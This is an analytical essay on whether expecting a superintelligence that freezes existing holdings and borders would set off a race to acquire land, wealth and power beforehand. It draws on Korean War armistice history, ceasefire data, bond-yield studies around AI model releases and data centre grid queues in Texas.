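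The Amazon also shows how such a refusal could fail. If people expect owners to succeed in pressuring the builders, or the governments that instruct them, they will acquire things after the cutoff and use their added wealth to lobby for moving it. Brito and Almeida recommend changing state constitutions so that legislators cannot alter a cutoff once it is set. A boundary-preserving superintelligence would need a rule at least that hard to change, and people would have to believe the rule would hold years before the AI existed, while they were still deciding what to buy or seize.

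## Histories of states taking territory before a line was fixed

Governments could fine the fishing fleets and pine owners who rushed to act before a restriction, or take back what they had gained, but states have no such authority above them. The closest precedent for a freeze of borders is how armies behave when they expect a ceasefire line to last. The Korean War is especially useful because negotiators fixed a line, let it lapse and later replaced it, while largely the same armies faced each other across the same hills.

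### A line that was good for thirty days

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. A year later, the UN Command, a mostly American and South Korean force, opened armistice talks with North Korea and its ally China. *Truce Tent and Fighting Front* (Hermes, 1966), reproduced on the website Korean War Online, is the US Army's official history of the two years that followed. Hermes had no reliable Chinese or North Korean records, so his figures for their losses and his account of their motives rest on American intelligence estimates.

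China and North Korea wanted to fix the armistice line at once, along the existing front. General Matthew Ridgway, who led the UN Command, wanted it to follow the front as it stood on the day the armistice took effect. He thought an early line would amount to a ceasefire, and that a ceasefire during the talks would badly weaken his side's position. Korean War Online's *The Resumption of Negotiations*, a chapter of the official history, describes the compromise Washington told him to accept. The existing front would become the armistice line if the two sides reached an armistice within thirty days. Otherwise the line would lapse, and they would revise it after settling everything else.

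The fight over one hill in late November 1951 is an especially clear case of an army taking ground because a line was about to become official. Both sides claimed the hill while staff officers were tracing the front. An American general telephoned the officer on the hill, who confirmed that the UN Command held it. A Chinese general then whispered to an aide that it would be theirs that night. An interpreter overheard him and the defenders were ready, but Chinese troops took the hill anyway, and the negotiators had to adjust the line.

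Other attacks that month were also fairly small. A South Korean division twice lost and retook White Horse Hill, and another division advanced up to two miles on a seven-mile front. The UN Command had planned a much larger offensive, but postponed it on 31 October and cancelled it on 11 November. American leaders thought they might have to hand back several kilometres in the negotiations, and saw little reason to lose men for ground they might not keep.

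The negotiators agreed on the line on 27 November. General James Van Fleet, who commanded the UN ground forces, then told his officers to do only what was necessary to hold their positions. Time magazine reported that UN soldiers could see their enemies drinking tea and playing volleyball. A British patrol found two grinning Chinese soldiers in a dugout and backed away without firing. Press reports of a halt in the fighting embarrassed Washington, and Ridgway said that Van Fleet's headquarters had exceeded its authority. Both sides still kept their attacks small.

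When the line lapsed on 27 December, captured ground could count again, but no rush followed. According to Korean War Online's *The Active Defense*, Van Fleet planned no offensive because the enemy had dug in too well for ordinary artillery to dislodge, and the likely gains did not justify the casualties. Planners estimated that the UN Command would suffer close to 200,000 casualties in an advance to a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, well inside North Korea.

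The official history's monthly figures show how far the fighting fell, and how sharply it rose again before the armistice.

| Month | State of the talks | UN Command casualties | Chinese and North Korean casualties (US estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1951 | Talks resume | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| November 1951 | Line agreed on the 27th | 11,000 | 50,000 |
| December 1951 | Line lapses on the 27th | 3,000 | 20,000 |
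| January 1952 | No line in force | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| February to April 1952 | No line in force | under 2,500 a month | 11,000 to 13,000 a month |
| April 1953 | Talks resume after a long recess | 4,343 | 10,500 |
| May 1953 | Final UN offer on the 25th | 7,570 | 16,454 |
| June 1953 | Agreement on prisoners on the 8th | 23,161 | 36,346 |
| July 1953 | Armistice on the 27th | 29,629 | 72,112 |

The line explains only part of the lull. Casualties were already falling in November, before the agreement, and winter made attacks harder. But casualties stayed low into April, after the line had lapsed and the worst of the cold had passed. By then, strong defences and the lack of any armistice in sight probably mattered more.

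### The last offensives

The talks dragged on mainly because the UN Command refused to return prisoners who did not want to go home. Fighting could become heavy even without a deadline. Korean War Online's *Cold Front* describes bitter battles in October and early November 1952, more than eight months before the armistice.

In spring 1953, attacks began to follow the talks more closely. Korean War Online's *The Last Offensive* reports that Chinese guns began shelling a group of outposts about ten miles from the conference site on 25 May, the day the UN Command made its final offer. Infantry attacked on 28 May. The defenders withdrew the next day, after more than 150 had been killed and 245 wounded. The UN Command put Chinese casualties at roughly 3,000.

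Two days after the agreement on prisoners, the Chinese began their biggest attack in two years. By 18 June, they had pushed South Korean troops back an average of three kilometres along a thirteen-kilometre front. The South Koreans suffered over 7,300 casualties and their enemies an estimated 6,600, a total of about 14,000 for about 39 square kilometres.

On the same day, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, who opposed the armistice, put the agreement in doubt by releasing Korean prisoners who had refused to go back to the North. The official history says that ground operations then declined until talks resumed on 10 July. But it also records that the Chinese attacked again on 24 June and took several outposts within days.

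Their largest offensive began on the night of 13 July, when parts of five Chinese armies attacked the Kumsong salient, a bulge in the front that South Korean divisions held. The Chinese advanced about six miles. The UN Command retook some of the ground but not the bulge, and estimated Chinese casualties at over 28,000. The last week was mostly quiet. But on the final day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, artillery fire continued for the twelve hours between the signing and the ceasefire.

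The Chinese gained a straighter front, which the armistice line then followed. But the attacks were probably only partly about land. In July, Chinese troops also fought for hills inside the planned demilitarised zone, which both armies had to leave, so they soon had to give up what they took. General Mark Clark, Ridgway's successor, thought the main purpose was to give the South Koreans a "bloody nose" and show them that marching north would be harder than they claimed. The attacks fell mostly on South Korean units, which fits his explanation. They also let the Chinese present the war as ending in a victory.

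A freeze would create the same deadline for these other aims. If a boundary-preserving superintelligence will soon stop all invasions, a government that wants to invade its neighbour to weaken or humiliate it has to do so before then, even if it doesn't want any of the neighbour's land.

### Bosnia and Ukraine

The end of the Bosnian war partly resembles the Korean summer. In early September 1995, the parties accepted that a settlement would give 51% of Bosnia to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats and 49% to the Serbs, who had held about 70%. NATO aircraft were then bombing the Bosnian Serb army, and Croatian and Bosnian government forces were advancing quickly in the west. Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that he had urged them to take certain towns while they still could. Sanski Most and Mrkonjić Grad fell around 10 October, just before a ceasefire took effect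 on the 12th.

The Dayton agreement kept the federation's share at the 51% agreed in advance, so the federation had to give some land back, including Mrkonjić Grad. Agreeing on shares had not stopped the fighting, because the two sides still had to decide which places each would get, and captured towns could be traded. Serb weakness also made the attacks easier than usual, and the Croatian and Bosnian armies would have had reason to advance even if no conference had been planned.

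The 2025 talks about freezing the front in Ukraine provide weaker evidence, because Russia was already attacking before they began. More fighting during the talks might just be the same war continuing. The proposed terms suggest a better test. An American draft made public in November 2025 would have frozen the front where it stood in the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, but required Ukraine to leave the part of Donetsk it still held. If Russia had expected those terms to take effect, it should have moved its effort south, where it would keep any village it captured before the freeze. Russian troops instead kept fighting hard for Pokrovsk, in Donetsk. Russia may have wanted to pressure Ukraine, which objected to giving up the region, or may not have expected the talks to succeed.

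### Violence before ceasefires in general

Historians remember Korea and Bosnia partly for their dramatic final offensives, so these cases probably exaggerate how often armies rush to take territory before a ceasefire. A fairer test would include ceasefires regardless of what preceded them. *Bayesian Hidden Markov Models for Latent Variable Labeling Assignments in Conflict Research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this. It combines weekly battle deaths from civil conflicts in 170 countries between 1989 and 2018 with a worldwide record of ceasefires.

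Weekly deaths vary a lot, so the researchers used a model that places each country in one of three hidden states: no violence, stable violence or intensified violence. The model infers the state from the pattern of deaths and estimates how likely a country is to move from one state to another. The researchers then checked whether those chances differ in the two weeks before a ceasefire starts.

By the model's estimates, violence is more likely to escalate just before a ceasefire. An average country with stable violence has about a 0.25% chance of moving to intensified violence in an ordinary week, and about a 1.4% chance in each of the two weeks before a ceasefire. For a country with intensified violence, the chance of becoming peaceful the next week falls from about 9% to under 3%. Even with the increase, a country with stable violence has less than a 3% chance of escalating over the two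 weeks.

The direction of cause is uncertain. Armies may fight harder to improve their position before a ceasefire, or heavy losses may persuade them to accept one. Williams and colleagues think both happen. The ETH Board's *Why conflict parties cease fighting*, which summarises related research, reports that parties are more likely to agree to ceasefires in particularly bloody months. If heavy losses lead to ceasefires, deaths would rise beforehand even if nobody had been trying to seize anything.

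The study also provides little evidence about land, because it counts deaths, covers only conflicts within states, and leaves out ceasefires meant to end a war for good, which are the ones most likely to settle who governs which territory. It doesn't show what armies do when they expect a ceasefire that never comes. For example, it would not count the last weeks of 1951 in Korea, when both sides were trying to reach an armistice and mostly held back, as a period before a ceasefire.

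### What an early line can do

Governments that expected a freeze without knowing its date would be more like the armies in Korea in January 1952 than in July 1953. Those armies held back in January 1952 and attacked when a settlement seemed weeks away, so governments, like buyers of land, might well wait until a freeze seemed close. They could also have years to prepare, whereas large armies were already in the field when the deadlines came in Korea and Bosnia. A long warning might therefore lead to a military build-up first and a rush for territory later.

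Fixing the line early seems to have saved lives in the short run, but Admiral Turner Joy, the UN Command's chief negotiator, believed that it added a full year of war for the United States. He thought that once the line was agreed, the UN Command lacked the military pressure to make its opponents more reasonable. Korean War Online puts UN casualties at over 125,000 during the fifteen months of deadlock over prisoners. At the casualty rate of October 1951, the UN Command would have suffered that many in little more than six months, so sustained attacks would have saved lives only if they had ended the war very quickly. The length of the deadlock also makes it doubtful that capturing a few more hills would have been enough to force a settlement.

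Ridgway's concern about a pause in the fighting was partly justified. The Chinese army in Korea grew from an estimated 377,000 men on 1 November 1951 to 642,000 by the new year. Between July 1951 and April 1952, Chinese and North Korean artillery supplies rose from 8,000 rounds to over 40,000. The competition had shifted from taking land to building up forces, and the Chinese used some of that added strength in 1953. Nobody enforced the line in Korea, and it formally lapsed after thirty days. A reliable protector would make such a build-up much less useful, because no army could use it to take land after the freeze.

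If the line drawn in November 1951 had been permanent, the Chinese would have had no territorial reason to attack the Kumsong salient, because they would have had to hand it back. They might still have attacked to punish the South Koreans. Even a permanent line would not have protected the hill that changed hands while the staff officers were drawing their map, because the negotiators recorded the front as it stood when they finished.

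## What market prices, surveys and testimony show

The armies in Korea could follow the negotiations and tell roughly when a line was about to become permanent. Nobody has that kind of notice about superintelligence, but some people already talk as if a deadline were close. Technology workers in San Francisco joke and worry about a "permanent underclass" of everyone who hasn't built up wealth by the time AI and robots can do all human work. This fear is about wages disappearing and doesn't involve a superintelligence that protects existing holdings, but the incentive is much the same because what people own by a certain date would determine what they have permanently.

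### Jokes, beliefs and job offers

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who spends much of her time among people who build AI, wrote an essay on the subject for The New York Times. Sun (2026) says in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* that the essay took her two and a half months and more than 50 interviews with researchers, economists and people who work on policy. She has also had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, she recalls asking them how an ordinary 17-year-old should prepare for the future, and most told her they had no idea.

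Sun says the underclass talk is in many ways "an edgy joke" and thinks most people do not literally believe it. Almost everywhere, she found a narrower belief that AI will put very many people out of work within a few years, whether or not new jobs appear later. Someone who believes only this has a reason to save a year's wages, but no particular reason to think that today's fortunes will last forever.

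Some people have nevertheless changed their plans. Sun says many young workers told her they were seeking jobs at AI companies because they feared ending up in the underclass. A friend of hers doing a doctorate at Berkeley said about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early for such jobs and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get one. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates give up their work to join the same companies.

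The Berkeley figure is one student's impression, passed on by a friend. The companies also pay enough to attract people who have never worried about an underclass, with packages of $100 million for a few researchers. Sun argues that an ordinary desire for money doesn't explain how many people are moving, because the AI community keeps telling its members that anyone without shares in a leading company will have no economic power later. She may be right, but someone who just wants to be rich would accept the same job offer as someone who fears being left without economic power. They should differ in whether they later sell some shares to buy a nice house, as the first person would, or keep the shares and go on renting a small flat.

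The little evidence from housing is weak. TBPN Digest's *Is the American dream obsolete?* (2026) reports that San Francisco estate agents were urging people to buy before OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares to the public, but agents earn commission on sales and so gain from urging people to buy. Buyers who took the advice might only have expected thousands of newly rich employees to push prices up, which is a reason to buy early in any boom town. The digest also notes that a quotation from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which had added to the anxiety, was fabricated.

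Some of the mood probably comes from the present job market. Moneywise quotes Sun telling The New Yorker that many technology workers cannot find even a normal salary while others earn more than anyone in the industry ever has. The first group would have reason to be anxious even if AI stopped improving.

If Sun's account is right, the people who say they have a deadline to get rich are joining the companies that build AI, which adds skilled workers to the AI race and takes them away from universities and independent research. A promise to protect existing holdings would do little to calm these people, since most of them are young and have few holdings. It might even make AI company stock more attractive, by assuring employees that nobody would confiscate it later. A promise of an equal share for everyone would address their fear much more directly.

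### Expecting AI and saving for it

San Francisco is a poor guide to what the rest of the world expects from AI, because few people have friends at OpenAI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a survey in which AI researchers and economists answered the same question about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median AI researcher expected it before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, although the answers depended on the wording. In another survey, 64% of European economists said that AI would raise global growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the next decade, though many of them added that they expected a smaller rise. The other 36% expected no change.

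These answers are at least three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. At the time, though, most economists did not think they were in the last few years in which a person could get ahead.

Expectations alone aren't enough to infer what people do with their money, because someone who believes in advanced AI could reasonably save more or less than before. Someone who fears losing a job will save more, as will someone who thinks wealth will soon permanently determine everyone's position. But many of the researchers Sun spoke to expect cheap goods, long lives and perhaps a basic income for everyone, which together would reduce the need for a pension. It also makes no sense to save for a future in which AI has killed everybody.

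If a survey found that people who expect a superintelligence to protect existing holdings save more, that would not establish a race, because they might be saving out of fear of unemployment. Researchers could come closer with an experiment that shows every participant the same forecast of when AI will replace workers, and tells a randomly chosen half that present owners will keep their shares of wealth afterwards. If that half planned to save more, fear of unemployment could not explain the difference. Telling some of that half that everyone else has heard the same news would test whether rivalry raises planned saving further.

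### Why interest rates should rise

The prices investors pay reveal some of their expectations, and investors risk losing money if those expectations are wrong. Chow and his co-authors argue that the best price to watch is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation.

People generally prefer to spread their spending over their lives. If they expect to be far richer in twenty years, they will want to borrow now or at least save less, and lenders can charge more. If they expect to be dead in twenty years, they will also save less. Fast growth and extinction should therefore both push long-term real rates up. The simplest version of the theory is

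*r = ρ + γg + δ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, *γ* is 1. With an impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, which is how Chow and his co-authors define transformative AI that goes well, the rate would be 31%.

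The paper tested the link between real interest rates and growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, the economy tended to grow faster over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies have much in common, so there are far fewer independent cases than it seems. The paper also uses inflation forecasts from 89 countries and a test that identifies changes in expected growth from news about patents, and both support the same link.

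In the argument's original version, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that transformative AI was unlikely within that time unless markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded at the end of March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

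Low rates are good evidence that investors as a whole do not confidently expect such AI, but much weaker evidence that they think it very unlikely. As an example, we can apply the theory, with the numbers above, to a thirty-year loan, assuming that growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 30% ten years from now.

| Chance that growth jumps in ten years | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
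| 0% | 3.00% |
| 0.5% | 3.02% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 5.30% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

Even at a 50% chance of 30% growth, the interest rate is much closer to its ordinary level than to the level it would reach if that growth were certain. After twenty years of such growth, people would be so rich that an extra dollar would mean almost nothing to them, so lenders value the bond almost entirely for what it would pay if growth stays slow. They also place no value on what it would pay after extinction, because no one would be alive to spend the money.

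Cleo, the investor choosing between a fund and desert land, needed to see only about a 0.5% chance of a freeze to buy the land. If everyone gave transformative AI a chance that small, the thirty-year rate would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. Rates move more than that on many ordinary days, so no study of them could detect the effect.

The theory also treats growth as having more of the same goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that growth "is not really one thing". A tenth television is worth little to its owner, but a new kind of good can make an extra dollar more valuable. Someone who thought a treatment for ageing would go on sale in 2045 at a very high price would have a very good reason to save for it. If enough people thought so, expecting AI could lower interest rates.

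### Bond yields when a new model comes out

Interest rates respond to central banks, government borrowing, wars and much else, so little can be inferred about AI from their level alone. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) instead look at how rates move when AI companies release new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

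Yields on American government bonds, the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, fell around the releases of new AI models. For some bonds the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields were still lower six weeks later. Yields on bonds protected against inflation fell too, so falling inflation cannot be the whole explanation. If new models make people expect faster growth, the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

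To check whether chance could explain the drop, Andrews and Farboodi compared it with yield movements around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, ten-year bond yields fell more than they did around almost all the random sets. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value is 0.039, meaning that a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%. A second test, which keeps the real spacing of the releases but shifts the yield record forwards and backwards in time, gives 8% for the shorter period and 15% for the longer one.

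They also divided the releases according to whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later at the time. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 over the shorter period, but did not move significantly around the 13 where it moved later. Those 13 may not have been disappointing enough to raise yields, because on average forecasters slightly raised their estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 when they came out. That estimate has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023, which is hard to reconcile with low interest rates unless investors disagree with the forecasters or expect human-level AI to change the economy much less than Chow and his co-authors assume.

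The result holds up under many checks. Removing any one release changes little, and the pattern remains for long-dated bonds after Andrews and Farboodi adjust for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. There are still two reasons for caution. Much of the fall comes in the two or three weeks before a release, which might mean that news leaked from early testers or that something else was moving yields. Releases also came so often in 2025 that every trading day of the year lies within 30 days of one. Separating their effects requires assuming that each release moves yields in the same way and that the effects add up.

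The choice of models also matters. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added models that anyone can download and modify, such as those from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. His sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so they hardly moved over all 47. He found no meaningful difference by model quality or by whether a model moved the Metaculus date. Andrews and Farboodi report that their result holds when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two companies with open models, but Björkegren's list of open models is longer.

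Open and closed models use similar technology, so if the difference in investors' reactions is real, it may reflect who will profit from AI. A closed model's earnings go mainly to its owner, while any company can build on an open one. That explanation would be closer to the worry about an underclass than a change in expected growth would. Björkegren offers it as one of several possible explanations and warns that the release dates might coincide with other news.

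### Reading a fall in yields

On the simplest reading, each release in the Andrews and Farboodi sample lowered the annual consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points, most of an ordinary growth rate of 2%. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance investors saw of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 points. Three years of rapid progress in AI seems unlikely to have persuaded investors of either, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations.

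Maresca, whose savings model predicts sharply higher interest rates, has since built another in which they fall. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe loans drops almost to zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who mainly hold safe bonds may expect their wages to lose value, so they save more and accept a lower return. If this is what moves yields, the fear of being left behind is already affecting the bond market, although there it leads people to buy safe bonds as insurance.

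In Ricardo Caballero's model, which Andrews and Farboodi also discuss, rich households save a larger part of what they gain, so if AI enriches them, demand for safe assets rises. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that Treasury bonds become safer, because faster economic growth would help the American government pay its debts. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should fall when a good AI model appears, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of that kind.

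None of these explanations involves anyone racing to own more before a cutoff. A general race should raise interest rates. In Maresca's savings model, the rush to own capital pushes thirty-year rates to about 12%. Björkegren puts the average yield on long-term American government bonds in 2023 and 2024 at around 4.25%, before subtracting inflation. Good news about AI should also lead savers in such a race to sell bonds, which would raise yields, but the study of 30 releases found that yields fell. There was no clear rush into shares either. For most of the period around a release, the American stock market and the chip maker Nvidia did about as well as they did around random dates.

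The public as a whole is almost certainly not saving the way Maresca's households do, probably because most investors do not expect AI to make the distribution of wealth permanent, or have never considered it. Their current saving therefore does not show what they would do if they came to expect it. A few thousand people who already expect it could also be buying capital from everyone else without visibly affecting interest rates, and the young workers Sun describes may be an early example.

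A freeze would have a more distinctive effect on the price of property that might be seized now. Farmland near a disputed border presumably sells for less than equally good farmland further inland, because an army might take it. If investors began to expect a superintelligence that would prevent invasions, the two prices should move closer together, and it is hard to see why an ordinary AI boom would have that effect. But the prices might move apart first if buyers thought the neighbouring government also expected the freeze and would attack while it still could.

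## Acquisition of compute, energy and land by firms and states

Market prices combine the views of millions of investors, so a race among a few very large buyers might not show up in them. Companies that build AI data centres are the obvious buyers to check, because they are acquiring chips, electricity and land on an enormous scale. They may have several reasons, and what they buy and how they hold it gives some clues about which ones matter.

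### Chips, power and farmland

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Most of the third-quarter spending went on chips and data centre construction, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee.

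In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments, $14 billion more than their operations generated. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* reports that they cut purchases of their own shares by 83%. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to issue $95 billion with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

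A single data-center campus can use as much electricity as a city. Oracle told investors in September that six of eight buildings at a site in Abilene, Texas, were finished. The research group Epoch AI puts their combined power at 618 megawatts, as Kern (2026) notes in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. That would supply about 150,000 Texan homes at peak hours. Some companies avoid the grid altogether, as in Chevron's project to power a Microsoft site.

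Data centres do not need very much land, but the land they need is expensive. Jacobs, in *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land*, cites a projection that new data centres worldwide will need about 40,000 acres over five years, which would fit in a square eight miles across. Buyers want "powered land", meaning land with access to plenty of electricity. In Georgia, a developer bought a site for $4 million and sold it to Amazon a year later for $270 million.

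### A place in the Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid, and companies that want to connect a large data centre have to apply and wait. Requests from large users rose from 63 to 226 gigawatts in the year to November 2025, according to Friedman's *Inside Texas’s AI Data Center Queue* (2026). By late July 2026, they had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The grid's record peak demand is about 91 gigawatts.

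A place in the queue can be valuable because the grid cannot serve everyone soon. ERCOT (2026) describes a new process, called Batch Zero, for studying many projects together and dividing the available capacity among them. It in effect protects some existing claims, because some projects that have already completed their studies keep the capacity they were due to get. Others compete for what remains and may receive all or part of what they asked for, or have to wait. Projects that don't qualify must join a later round.

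People who never intend to run a data centre can still profit from a site for one. Commercial Observer's *Rise of the Data Center ‘Wildcatters’* (2026) reports that rural land once worth $2 per square foot can sell for $25 once it has secured power. It quotes one person in the business as saying that many entrepreneurs hope to turn land that costs $50 million into $300 million.

Suppose a developer, Dana, buys such a site for $50 million and requests 1,000 megawatts. Batch Zero requires security of $50,000 per megawatt, or another $50 million. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules that would return only a fifth of her remaining security if she withdrew. Assuming she could resell the bare land for what she paid, she would lose about $40 million if she failed and gain $250 million if she succeeded, so the attempt is worthwhile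 if her chance of success is above about 14%. CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design* mentions a further proposed fee of $50,000 per megawatt, due at the final agreement, which would raise that threshold to about 17%. If ERCOT required no money, the attempt would be worthwhile at almost any chance of success.

A superintelligence that protected existing holdings might well not count Dana's place in the queue as one of them. Kidder Mathews' *When Power Becomes the Property* explains that the right to electricity usually comes from a contract with the utility and does not automatically pass to whoever buys the land. A signed power agreement also adds far more to a site's price than a place in the queue does. An AI that protected only land and equipment would leave Dana with expensive land but no protected claim to electricity.

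### How much of the queue is real

Few of the projects in the queue were close to operating in April 2026. The breakdown below comes from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on | 3.2 | 0.7% |
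| Already using power | 5.9 | 1.3% |

A project without studies may be genuine but new, so 72% is not an estimate of the speculative share. Weber (2026) reports in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* that ERCOT's preliminary sorting for Batch Zero excluded 373 projects requesting a combined 300-plus gigawatts and admitted 362 requesting 191.8 gigawatts. Even the admitted projects may never go ahead. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

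Part of the excess is double counting, because developers who don't know which utility can connect them fastest apply to several. Private equity funds, land brokers and shell companies also take places in the queue in the hope of selling them, according to POWER Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*. Its author works for a data centre operator, which presumably competes with these speculators for power.

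The pattern extends beyond Texas. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* reports that developers have asked for 1,066 gigawatts across the United States, and that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to supplying about 28% of it. When the utility Exelon began requiring financial guarantees, the data centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 gigawatts to about 11. Some developers who dropped out may have been serious but short of money.

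The remaining demand could still be huge. AEP Texas, a utility serving part of the state, has contracts for 41 gigawatts by 2030, nearly half of the ERCOT grid's record demand.

Batch Zero also set a deadline for developers, with draft rules published in March and technical studies due by 10 July. Total requests to ERCOT were about 446 gigawatts in April, 438 in June and 474 in late July. The queue had grown much faster over the winter, so these totals show no obvious rush before the deadline. Newcomers would have had trouble completing the studies in time, and they had less to gain from applying at the last minute because ERCOT rewarded work that developers had already done. Existing applicants may still have hurried to finish their studies.

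### The pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centre projects and a pause in approvals until it was complete. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, then said it would not let new data centres start drawing power until it had checked them, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The research firm BNEF warned that the order could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Developers with a place in the queue therefore still depended on the state to honour it.

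In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. The regulator returned to normal reviews on 16 November, and its first permit afterwards appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. By then, Abbott had lost an election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised another pause after she takes office on 19 January. Developers therefore have about nine weeks to get permits before an expected restriction. A surge in applications during those weeks would be better evidence of a rush than anything before August, because few could have foreseen a pause then.

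ERCOT's audit, which it planned to finish on 10 December, may not reveal much about individual projects. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects had answered ERCOT's questions by 3 December, but only six of more than 400 were willing to publish their answers.

### Power stations that get paid even if nobody uses them

Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest in *AI Sovereignty* that countries will want their own AI infrastructure to strengthen their economies, compete with rivals and increase their national power. They build a qualitative model in which one country's fear of another's AI capabilities can start an arms race. Countries in the model compete for chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, and may try to damage their rivals' supplies. The paper cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones.

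Damage of this kind could matter a great deal before a freeze. If unclaimed resources were split in proportion to existing holdings, a country that destroyed half of its only rival's holdings would raise its share as much as if it had doubled its own holdings. Countries racing to acquire resources could therefore start destroying their rivals' resources whenever bombing a power station is cheaper than building one.

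The United States has so far concentrated on building. PJM Interconnection runs a grid that serves about 67 million people in 13 states. Heatmap's *How Trump Made an Electricity Price Deal With Democrats* describes a plan, agreed by the White House and the governors of all 13, to obtain $15 billion of new power generation there. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, data centres would guarantee the revenue "whether they show up and use the power or not". The payments would last 15 years.

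The plan would pay for a power station even if it stood idle, and this guarantee directly serves the stated aim of adding generation while protecting consumers. If the data centres never arrived, someone would still have to pay for the power stations, and the governors do not want it to be households. A government preparing for a freeze might offer the same guarantee, because a power station lasts for decades, but the guarantee would make sense even if no one expected a superintelligence.

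The federal government is also considering data centre projects on land it already owns, which would not add to its territory. TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land* reports 35 applications, including one for a 9,000-acre site with its own small nuclear reactors.

### Telling the motives apart

Firms and governments could be buying compute, energy and land because customers want AI, because they want to build the best AI first, or because they expect a superintelligence to protect existing holdings. These motives would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

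| Evidence | Ordinary demand | AI race | Expected freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Rent or buy, whichever is cheaper | Rent or buy, whichever is faster | Buy, because a lease runs out |
| Use | Serve paying customers | Train and test new models | Possibly leave assets idle |
| Main purchases | Chips and power in line with expected sales | The newest chips, and power for them | Land, power stations and minerals |
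| Response to a generous offer | Sell | Sell whatever the race does not require | Keep anything lasting |
| Stated reason | Sales | Staying ahead of rivals | Permanent ownership or security |

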